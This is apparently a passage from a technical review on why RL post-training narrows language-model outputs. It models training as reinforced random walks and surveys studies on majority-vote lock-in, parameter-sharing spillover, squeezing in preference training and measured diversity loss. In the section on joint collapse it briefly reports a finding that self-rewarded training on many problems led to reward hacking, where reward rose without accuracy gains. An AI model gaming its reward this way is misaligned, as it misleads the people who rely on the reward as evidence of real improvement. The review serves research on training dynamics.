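Part of this shape follows from the cut-off. A vertex's outgoing probabilities sum to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.95 and appear in the drawing. The average number of edges per vertex, counting both directions, therefore can't exceed 2. The informative results are that so many vertices developed a dominant edge and that these edges joined up. But they don't necessarily confine the walker. If every edge on a 20-step path has a probability of 0.95, the walker leaves the path at least once in 64% of attempts.

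### A short supervised phase

Hu and colleagues suggest briefly "reheating" the network when competition is greatest, before the tree freezes. They place this point near step 100 for the language model, when reward growth slowed and answers began to lengthen. They collected 3,933 of the model's own correct solutions to problems it solved less than 10% of the time, trained it to imitate them, and then resumed RLVR. The table gives percentages at the last reported checkpoint.

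| Test | Before RLVR | Standard RLVR | With the early supervised phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 training problems, pass@1 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| 512 training problems, pass@128 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Minerva, pass@1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Minerva, pass@128 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, pass@1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, pass@64 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

The supervised phase hardly changed pass@1 but raised pass@k at large k by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Standard RLVR reduced coverage below that of the starting model only on Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems.

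A supervised phase much later in training caused a sharp drop in reward, and further RLVR only restored the earlier level. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and say they used the same data both times, but their appendix describes different data. The late phase used 798 solutions, some from earlier versions of the model, to problems that the model at step 600 had failed in all 40 attempts. The learning rate was also two thirds higher.

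The bare-network experiments have a similar problem. The early intervention raised unlikely steps on the chosen paths to a probability of 0.1, and the late one raised them to 0.5. Suppose another problem's solution depends on five edges, each with a probability of 0.98, and the intervention promotes a competing edge at all five vertices. The chance of completing that solution falls from 90% to 53% with the weaker intervention and to 3% with the stronger one. The difference in strength alone could therefore explain why the late intervention did more damage. A fair test would use the same data and settings at both times.

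Independent theoretical work supports the claim that supervised training can break existing routes. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a model that learns several tasks in turn on a fixed graph without cycles. The paper proves that imitating complete solutions can overwrite earlier tasks, because it changes the probabilities at every vertex along the path. Training with hints about only the few difficult transitions can add new tasks while preserving the old ones.

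### When the vertices and edges change

The puzzle is small enough that Hu and colleagues could list its predictive states during training. They took the decision points the model was reasonably likely to reach and calculated what share duplicated another point's state. This share was close to 100% at the start, when the untrained model treated all points alike. It fell sharply as the model learned different moves for different situations, then rose again as the futures of those situations became alike. With probabilities rounded to four decimal places, it ended at about 93% for four-move problems and 84% for six-move problems. These figures come from a single random seed.

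The states split and merged because a predictive state is defined entirely by its probabilities. If training changes those probabilities, the result is by definition a different state, whereas a vertex in a reinforced walk remains the same vertex when its probabilities change.

Paths can also share a merged state without meeting on the board. Suppose a model solved all 700 four-move problems, including the 200 reserved for validation, with complete certainty. Two unrelated positions would then share a state if the same moves finished both problems. There would be 2,800 decision points but at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 possible sequences of remaining moves, so at least 2,680 of the points (about 96%) would count as duplicates, whichever positions the solutions passed through.

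If each vertex is an exact text, the graph is fixed, but different texts never share a vertex. If each vertex is a predictive state, different texts can share one, but the states change with training. Both the frozen-weight theorem and the summability test need a count of crossings for each lasting edge, which predictive states don't provide. We can't determine how this affects trapping in general, because training can split a state, which can give two problems separate choices, or merge two states, which can let reinforcement from one problem narrow the choices in another.

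Nobody can list the predictive states of a large language model. Some researchers instead build graphs by grouping a model's internal activations, but Hu and colleagues point out that these graphs change with the layer, the grouping method and the stage of training.

The edges can change too. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on paths through graphs with 1,000 vertices. Accuracy first approached 100%, then declined as the models began to jump between vertices that no edge connected. In graphs with 50 communities, it fell from 97% to 85%. In one graph analysed more closely, the most common error was to jump to a vertex three steps ahead, and such jumps increasingly led to vertices with many outgoing edges. These shortcuts provide new exits but bypass the less connected vertices in between, so they could either reduce trapping or increase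 it.

### Starting again with each sample

The theorem that a linearly reinforced walker never abandons an edge assumes a single endless walk. It therefore doesn't apply to a language model, which starts again from a prompt with each answer.

Restarts can confine a walker even without reinforcement. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a walk among clusters of easy steps, joined by rare, difficult ones. If a cluster has M states and a difficult step has a probability of about ε where it is available, leaving the cluster takes around M/ε steps. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, that is 10 million steps. A walk without restarts would eventually leave, but an answer of 1,000 steps has only about a 0.01% chance of doing so, and the next answer starts over. The paper also shows that searching for the rare steps and rewarding them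 reduces the time needed to leave a cluster. Using a similar model, *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds that RLVR reinforces existing paths and can forget some correct ones.

Mathematicians have used reinforced walks with restarts to model ants looking for food. Each ant walks from the nest until it finds food, and its route gains weight only after it arrives. In *Finding geodesics on graphs using reinforcement learning*, Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2020) reinforce the route after removing its loops. They prove that almost all ants eventually take a shortest route on series-parallel graphs, which consist of parts joined end to end or side by side. In *The forward-loop-erased ants walk*, Armfield and Mailler (2026) remove the loops in a different order and prove the same result for any finite graph whose shortest route has two edges.

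For example, suppose the nest has a direct edge to the food and a two-edge detour, and every edge has weight 1. Half of the ants start along the detour, but half of those turn back at its midpoint and choose again, so two thirds arrive by the direct edge, which increases its lead. After n ants, the number that have taken the detour grows only as √n, so after a million ants it is on the order of 1,000, or 0.1%. Ants never stop taking the detour, but its share shrinks to zero, which can't happen to any edge in the endless walk.

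The outcome also depends on the reinforcement rule. On one graph, Kious and colleagues find that the longer route can come to dominate if reinforcement is steeper than linear, whereas weaker reinforcement preserves every route's share. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (Kious, Mailler and Schapira, 2021) studies a rule that adds weight to every edge an ant crosses, including detours. On three example graphs, the ants fail to settle on the shortest path. This rule is closer to RLVR, which usually reinforces every token of a successful answer.

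### Edges that run one way

A model builds its answer by adding tokens and never goes back to an earlier text. The ants' preference for short routes depends on turning back, so it disappears if the edges in the example can be crossed in only one direction. The choice at the nest is then a Pólya urn, and both routes keep a lasting share. The detour's share shrinks only if the detour reaches the food less often than the direct route. If the detour succeeds in 90% of attempts and the direct route always succeeds, the detour's weight grows in proportion to the direct route's weight raised to the power 0.9, so its share falls very slowly.

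The "magic formula" assumes that crossings in both directions add to the same weight, so it does not apply to one-way edges. These allow a simpler description. *Random walks in Dirichlet environment* (Sabot and Tournier, 2016) explains that a linearly reinforced walk on one-way edges has an independent Pólya urn at each vertex. If we add an edge from every endpoint back to the prompt, the separate attempts join into one endless walk. On a finite graph where the prompt leads to every vertex, each option then keeps a positive share of the choices made at its vertex, so one-way edges do not make permanent trapping more likely under linear reinforcement.

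Strong reinforcement still traps the walker, but with a separate urn at each vertex, the trap has a different shape. By Rubin's race, the walker eventually uses only one exit from each vertex it keeps visiting. Routes from different prompts can then merge but never divide, much as in Hu and colleagues' inverse tree. This inference again assumes fixed vertices.

In *The Directed Edge Reinforced Random Walk*, Erhard, Franco and Reis (2019) study a walk with exponential weights in which crossing an edge backwards cancels a forward crossing. They prove that on any finite graph with a cycle, the walker eventually follows one closed circuit forever. The closest equivalent in a language model is text that repeats itself, though a length limit would interrupt it.

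### New prompts and tool results

Language models also reach states that did not exist when training began, because a search engine or program can return text the model did not choose, and a user can ask something new. Theorems for finite graphs then no longer apply, and those for growing graphs apply only if the graph grows by the rules they assume.

Tool results tend to make trapping less likely, because the tool supplies the text that comes next. They can move a model into an unfamiliar state even if all its own choices have become nearly certain. But the model usually writes the query, and if it always sends the same one, it may keep getting the same results.

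The effect of a new prompt depends on what counts as a vertex. If every distinct text is its own vertex, a new prompt starts a branch with its original weights, so earlier training can't confine the model there or help it with the new problem. Training is usually meant to improve performance on unseen problems, however. If the new prompt instead leads into an existing predictive state, both the model's skill and its narrowed choices carry over. Which of these happens depends on how a training step on one text changes the probabilities after another, and a graph with a separate weight for each edge can't represent that.

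## What happens when the weights are shared parameters rather than one number per edge?

In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so training on one output also changes the probabilities of others. This sharing can spread a collapse from one question to many. It can also raise the probability of an output that the model would otherwise almost never sample.

### The kernel

The kernel is a table of numbers with one row and one column for each output. To find the entry for A and B, take each parameter, multiply its effect on A's logit by its effect on B's logit, and add up the results over all parameters. After a small training step,

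change in B's logit = step size × sum over all outputs a of (kernel entry for B and a) × (push on a)

The push on an output is the change training would make to its logit if each output's logit were a separate parameter. In ordinary training on a sampled output, the push on that output is 1 minus its probability, and the push on every other output is the negative of its own probability.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 40%, B 20% and C 40%, and trains once on a sample of A with a step size of 1. The pushes are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Let each answer's kernel entry with itself be 1, and let C have no coupling to the other two. The result then depends on the entry for A and B:

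| Kernel entry for A and B | A after the step | B after the step | C after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate logits) | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| −0.8 | 70% | 8% | 22% |

With an entry of 0.8, B gains probability even though the model didn't sample it. This could happen if A and B were two wordings of the same claim. With an entry of −0.8, B loses more than half its probability.

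### A race between two answers

Hwang and colleagues worked out what this coupling does when training rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer to a multiple-choice question. Each vote usually uses eight samples. If five are B and three are D, B's push is 5/8 × 3/8, or about 0.23, and D's is −0.23. Two equally likely answers will often split five to three by chance, and whichever wins the vote is then more likely to win the next.

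Chance therefore matters only at the start. Once one answer leads by more than the noise of a few votes, the reward keeps widening its lead. With a separate logit for each answer, Hwang and colleagues prove that for small steps the runner-up wins with probability

P(Y > initial gap ÷ (σ × √step size))

In this formula, their lock-in law, Y is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two leading logits, and σ is a constant that adds up the noise in the votes, weighting early noise most heavily. In the limit of very small steps, only the two leading answers ever win.

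Suppose two leading answers start with 40.9% and 39.1% of the probability, and a third has 20%. With eight samples per step, σ is about 0.46. The runner-up then wins about 16% of the time with a step size of 0.01 and about 38% of the time with a step size of 0.1, because larger steps give each chance vote more influence. Smaller steps therefore make the model more likely to keep its initial preference, right or wrong, while larger steps bring the outcome closer to a coin toss. In both cases one answer takes over, unlike in Pólya's urn.

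### Spillover from the losing answers

In a network, pushing a trailing answer up or down also changes the logits of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. In one three-answer kernel they analyse, answers 1 and 2 start at 40% each. The votes tend to push answer 3 down and the other two up equally, so with separate logits answers 1 and 2 would stay level. With this kernel, however, the same pushes raise answer 2 about three times as much as answer 1.

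This moves the separatrix, the boundary between the starting points from which each leader would win without sampling noise. Answer 1 now has to start ahead, with roughly 41.7% to answer 2's 38.3%, for an even chance of winning. From an exact tie with a step size of 0.01, their formula gives answer 2 a 96% chance of winning. A smaller step raises that chance because it reduces the noise without moving the boundary. The mechanism favours whichever leader the shared parameters happen to help when the other answers decline, regardless of which answer is correct.

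The researchers tested the theory on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. They used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and trained each run on a single question until one letter reached 95%. Before training, they measured the kernel of the ten letters for every run and simulated the race 2,000 times with that kernel held fixed. They also derived a formula that includes spillover and needs no simulation.

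The table gives each forecast's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The table covers only runs whose outcome was open according to the simulation and in which no third answer was expected to catch the leaders.

| Model | Simulation with the measured kernel | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
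|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

Without spillover, the formula predicts barely better than chance for one model and worse than chance for another. It can never favour the runner-up, although spillover often does. It fits the outcomes only if the step size is multiplied by 12 to 40, which adds noise to make up for the shifts the formula leaves out. The simulation also predicted the outcomes better than a statistical model that the researchers had fitted directly to them, which is strong evidence that the kernel matters. The simulation's exact probabilities were less reliable. They were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest.

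In some runs, more than two answers compete to win. A check of the kernel before training flagged between 0.5% and 14% of runs, depending on the setting. In the flagged runs with at least three close letters, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time. With separate logits and small steps, a third letter would almost never win.

### When questions train together

Hwang and colleagues also trained on 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions, with parameters shared within each set. A training step on one other question moved the gap between a question's two leading answers about 28% as much as a step on the question itself. A question's own samples supplied 80% of the total push on its gap in sets of two but only 8% in sets of 64, and the rest came from the other questions. In the largest sets, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone.

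They kept training some of these sets for 300 steps, and in all 1,792 questions where one answer had reached 95%, that answer stayed ahead. The voting rule helps explain this, because even a single rival holding all of the remaining 5% would win a vote of eight samples only about once in 5,000 groups. This is good evidence that majority voting confines the model in practice, but not that it traps the model permanently, since every letter keeps a positive probability. The answers were also single letters with no reasoning before them, so the results could differ for long answers.

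In these sets, different questions could still end up with different letters. In a more severe failure, every question ends up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this might happen only when a model trains on many questions at once.

In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers and a logit that determines the choice. The logit is the question's own parameter plus λ times a parameter shared by all questions, where λ is the coupling strength. The shared parameter could represent a preference for a particular letter or number. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter receives all of it. Adding questions therefore makes each one take longer to settle, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow.

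The bias grows only while questions are undecided. If each vote uses three samples, that means probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Suppose λ is 0.1, and half of the questions start at 62% for one answer and half at 62% for the other. Before the questions settle, an accidental shared bias grows by a factor of about 1.67^(N/100):

| Number of questions | Growth of the shared bias |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times |
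| 500 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 171 times |

In simulations with these settings, collapse became more likely than not at about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its starting level with fewer questions but fell to chance with more, because every question got the same answer. The majority-vote reward still rose to its maximum in the collapsed runs. Doubling the coupling cut the threshold to about a fifth of its previous value. Populations in which every question started above 79% confidence never collapsed.

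Ding developed the theory to explain a pattern in language models. According to Ding, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that self-rewarded training was stable with up to 128 problems. With 512 or more, it was consistently prone to reward hacking, where the reward rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

To test the mechanism in a network, Ding trained small Transformers to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The standard network collapsed more often as the number of training problems grew. Another version gave opposite logits whenever the two groups of digits swapped places, so no parameter could push all problems towards the same answer, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back to it, it collapsed again, in nearly every run if the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared direction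 causes the collapse, at least on this task.

Forecasts from the initial kernel were much less successful, partly because the kernel changes during training. They ranked the runs by risk fairly well but predicted far too few collapses. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Hwang and colleagues had better results with a fixed kernel, probably in part because their models changed little before each race was settled.

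Rewarding correct answers may not remove the problem. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies RLVR with known answers and finds that finite batches bias training towards whichever solutions the model happened to sample. According to Ding, the paper also shows that the collapse can spread between questions with related meanings.

### Why a rewarded word can rise everywhere

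Sharing parameters also links the same word in different contexts. Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into one part that depends only on how similar the feature vectors of two texts are, and another that depends on how training changes the vectors themselves.

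The vectors are quite similar even for unrelated texts. The average similarity between samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Tomihari proves that if no pair of vectors has a negative similarity, the first part of the kernel raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context. If training rewards an answer that opens with "Certainly", this part of the kernel also makes unrelated answers more likely to open with "Certainly".

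When Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on rewards from a separate model, the entropy of the first token fell in every epoch, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the original model shrank when each was judged on the best of many samples. Part of the improvement therefore came from more often producing good answers that the original model could already produce.

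The theory is less complete than the experiment. Tomihari argues that a positive reward strengthens whatever the model already prefers, because the model samples its preferred outputs most often. But if every output earned the same positive reward, the expected change would be zero even with shared parameters, as it is when a model is retrained on its unselected outputs. So the narrowing must also depend on differences in reward or on sampling noise. The proof also omits the second part of the kernel, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

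### Lowering one answer can concentrate the rest

Edge weights in the walk never fall, but training often makes an output less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most of the lost probability can go to the output that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

Training lowers an output's probability by reversing the update that would raise it. With a step size of 1 and separate logits, the penalised output's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and each other output's logit rises by that other output's own probability. The most likely of the other outputs therefore gets the largest rise. The next table shows one such step.

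| Output | Before | After a penalty on D | After a penalty on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by nine points, mostly because B and C become less likely. Penalising A spreads probability over the alternatives. A penalty can therefore narrow or broaden the model's output distribution, depending on how likely the penalised output was.

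This helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that penalties on wrong attempts encourage exploration. In this kind of training, the model samples those attempts itself, so they are usually fairly likely outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often uses rejected responses that people or other models wrote in advance, and these may already be very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the penalty only once a rejected response has become improbable.

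Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing when they applied this kind of preference training to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The probability of nearly every response they tracked fell, including responses similar to the preferred one, but the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

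Training the model first on both the preferred and the rejected responses reduced the effect. This made the rejected responses likely enough that a later penalty could lower their probability without also lowering that of other responses. Before preference training, ChatGPT and Claude both slightly favoured the standard model over the one given this extra training. After four epochs of preference training, ChatGPT favoured the model with the extra training in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%.

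### Later training can undo earlier reinforcement

In a linearly reinforced walk, a large difference between edge weights takes a long time to reverse. If two edges have weights of 990 and 10, the walker must cross the lighter one 980 more times than the heavier one before their weights are equal. Suppose instead that a model gives answer A a probability of 99% and answer B 1%, with a separate logit for each. If developers then train it on examples of B with a step size of 0.1, the two answers become equally likely after about 28 examples.

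Ren and Sutherland's remedy shows such a reversal in practice. Supervised training made the rejected responses much more likely, and preference training then made them less likely again. The probability of the model's own top choices also fell at the start of preference training, whereas it had risen under the standard method.

A learner can therefore leave a region that earlier training had made dominant, but something has to push it out. Here, that was the 28 examples of B, which came from outside the model. If the model had to sample them itself, it would produce B only about once in 100 attempts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that RLVR can also improve performance on the current task while making the behaviour needed for a later task too rare to sample and reward. The later task would then be harder to learn through further RLVR.

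Overwriting can also remove useful variety. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute part of the loss of coverage in RLVR to interference. Reinforcing likely solutions lowers the probability of correct but unlikely ones, so the model forgets how to solve some harder problems. Reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting than supervised training on the same model, because it stays closer to the original probabilities, according to an argument by Shenfeld and colleagues cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

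### Reaching outputs the model never sampled

The trapping theorems for reinforced walks assume that an unused edge keeps its old weight while the others grow. That assumption fails when parameters are shared. If a correct argument has a probability of one in a billion, a model with separate weights would need about a billion attempts, on average, before it could reinforce the argument once. But if each training step on related problems raises the argument's logit by 0.01 relative to the alternatives, its probability reaches about one in a thousand after some 1,400 steps, even if the model never samples it during that time. A model that is in practice confined on one problem can therefore escape because of what it learns on others.

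Ren and Sutherland measured this kind of transfer during supervised training by tracking responses that were not in the training data. Rewordings of the trained answer became more likely at first, while random strings of words became less likely throughout. As the model became more confident in the trained answer, each training step had less effect on similar responses, and competition with the trained answer eventually lowered their probability.

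Training can also make a bad response more likely because it is similar to a good one. When the model trained on answers to several questions, an answer to one question kept becoming more likely as a response to the others. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model uses facts from one answer to respond to an unrelated question.

Whether sharing helps or harms therefore depends on what the shared parameters encode. If they encode a habit that ignores the question, such as a favourite letter, reinforcement from many questions adds up and can lead to joint collapse. If they encode a method that works on many problems, success on one problem makes success on others more likely. Ding's theory includes a related protection, in which a step that makes the model more confident in its current answer to one question does the same for other questions, even when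 their answers differ. With the settings in the earlier example, this coupling prevents collapse at any number of questions if it is at least about a fifth as strong as the harmful one. But it protects wrong answers as well as right ones, so it preserves differences between questions without necessarily improving accuracy.

Both effects can also occur in the same training run. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on its own majority answers to competition problems. It learned to solve some problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong, possibly by transferring reasoning from related problems, but did worse on others after training repeatedly reinforced wrong answers. Transfer could also explain the newly solved problems that Chen and colleagues reported. Neither result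 establishes that transfer occurred, because a model with a low but positive initial success rate could have found those solutions by ordinary sampling.

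## Does the loss of diversity measured in large models amount to confinement?

Large language models lose much of their diversity in training. On some tasks the loss amounts to confinement in practice, because hundreds of samples contain only one or two of the many valid answers. Studies so far have not shown that models are permanently trapped, and several have reversed part of the loss. The apparent size of the loss depends heavily on what researchers measure.

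### What the different measures detect

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How uncertain the model is about each next token | Whether the uncertainty concerns ideas or only words |
| Variety of wording | How many different words and phrases appear | That all the phrases express one idea |
| Variety of meaning | How far apart whole answers are, as judged by a separate network | That some of the variety consists of mistakes |
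| Number of solution methods | How many different methods turn up in a sample | That one method accounts for nearly all answers |
| Pass@k | Whether any of k attempts is correct | How many ways the model has of being correct |

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 either as 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 or as 20 × 6 − 3 × 6. Before training, it uses each method half the time and words each in ten equally likely ways. After training, it still uses each method half the time, but words each in only one way. The entropy of its answers falls from 4.3 bits to 1 bit, and the chance that two answers match word for word rises from 5% to 50%, while the chance that they use the same method stays at 50%.

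Counting the distinct methods a model uses can also hide a change in how often it uses each one. Suppose a model uses four methods equally often, and training moves their shares to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. A researcher who draws 500 samples will still find all four about 98% of the time. But the chance that two samples use different methods has fallen from 75% to 6%.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, apply this last measure to correct answers only and call it pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

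PCMD = 1 − sum over methods of (share of correct answers that use the method)²

Pass@k and the number of methods found both tend to rise when a model becomes more accurate, but PCMD doesn't. Say model A is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four methods. Model B is always right but uses one method 85% of the time and three others 5% each. In eight attempts, B finds 2.0 methods on average and A only 1.3, yet B's PCMD is 0.27 and A's is 0.75.

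### Where in training diversity falls

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter models for each prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base model's.

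| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came from training on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the stage that resembles a reinforced walk, slightly increased its diversity. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, lost little diversity.

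However, some of RL-Zero's remaining variety consists of mistakes. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among only the correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and less than 10% did on HumanEval, a programming test where training had mostly removed varied wrong answers.

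In story writing, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring wording alone would have missed the loss. The researchers removed the reasoning that comes before each final answer, so they can't tell whether Think still reached similar answers by different routes.

### How few solutions hundreds of samples reveal

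d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which a program checks each answer and identifies which valid solution it is. In algebra and an arithmetic game, different solutions are different routes to the same result. In graph colouring, Python programming and a planning task with ingredients, they are different valid results.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five tasks with three forms of RLVR lowered PCMD in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and after training it did so for as few as 22.

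Seven commercial models were also highly concentrated. On the first three difficulty levels, the commercial models solved 99% of the problems with an average PCMD of 0.23. The most diverse small model solved only 27% but had a PCMD of 0.57. This comparison can't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because it doesn't include the commercial models' own base versions.

The researchers then drew 512 answers per problem from one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest of the three levels, it produced an average of 1.3 different valid outputs per Python problem, out of about 355. In algebra it produced about one, although each problem had at least five known solutions. It found a larger share of the solutions in the planning task, five to seven out of 16 or 17. The second 256 draws still added more than half a solution per planning problem, but almost nothing in the harder algebra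 problems.

This is practical confinement under the benchmark's prompts, but those prompts contributed to it. The algebra prompts included guidance on the order of operations, and without it, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution on average. Small Qwen models trained with RLVR didn't recover in this way and still produced a single solution in every algebra comparison that could be made.

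Measured diversity also depends on what counts as a distinct solution. In one comparison of two training methods on Python, the more diverse model's lead fell from 0.43 to 0.08 solutions per problem when the researchers counted closely related outputs as one.

### When number and evenness move in opposite directions

In a self-training loop, a model can lose rare words while using the remaining ones more evenly. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own text for nine rounds. With exact sampling at a temperature of 1, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words in a 13,000-word text. But the chance that two words picked at random were the same fell by almost half, because the most common words made up less of the text.

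The sampling temperature during training determined which measures of diversity rose. The most common word began to lose share at a temperature of about 0.93, but the number of different words began to grow only at about 1.04. Between these temperatures, the same texts showed a gain in diversity by the first measure and a loss by the second. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, found a consistent decline in the diversity of vocabulary, syntax and meaning over repeated rounds, especially in creative tasks.

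Srivastava also found that fine-tuning on human text could reduce the number of different words a model used and even out their use while its predictions improved. A smaller, more evenly used vocabulary is therefore not a reliable sign of damage. Word counts provide even less evidence about ideas.

### Does RLVR find solutions beyond the base model's reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base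 model couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

The inference from overtaking is weaker, though. On any single problem, the model with the higher success rate is ahead at every k, so the base model can overtake the trained model only in an average over problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a general limit on how often two average pass@k curves can cross. A crossing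 shows that the trained model became worse at some problems, but it may have learned to solve others.

Several later results fit this reading. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that preserves a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's benefit comes from preventing that loss. Chen and colleagues found that standard RLVR can enable a model to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

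Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity and found that the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model typical of the base model's own answers. They did this for only two problems, and perplexity averages over every token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one decisive step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a step that is certain. Sampling from the base model would almost never produce that answer, even though its perplexity would look normal.

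### Why no successes doesn't mean no chance

Finite sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model fails a problem on all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,024 failures with no success, the limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were one in a billion, a researcher would need about three billion attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

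Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Calling a solution "beyond the base model's reach" is therefore useful only if the number of attempts is stated.

Sampling settings can also make a likely step impossible. Yue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues all used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in their main tests. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 90% and another 10%. The temperature changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and the top-p rule then removes the less likely one. An approach that sampling from the original probabilities would produce once in ten attempts never appears. A model with more concentrated probabilities loses more options this way, so such tests may exaggerate how completely RLVR eliminates an approach.

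Noise can also create apparent gains. Suppose a model fails a problem in all 256 attempts before training and solves it once in 256 attempts afterwards. If its success rate never changed, that success was equally likely to fall in either batch, so it is no evidence of learning. Chen and colleagues calculate that a gain needs at least five successes, all after training, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

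### Building new solutions from familiar steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the question with a small Transformer whose training data they controlled completely. The model learned rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

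The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. The pretrained model's failures suggest that its average success rate on these problems was at most about one in 11,000, which is much stronger evidence than a handful of failures on one problem.

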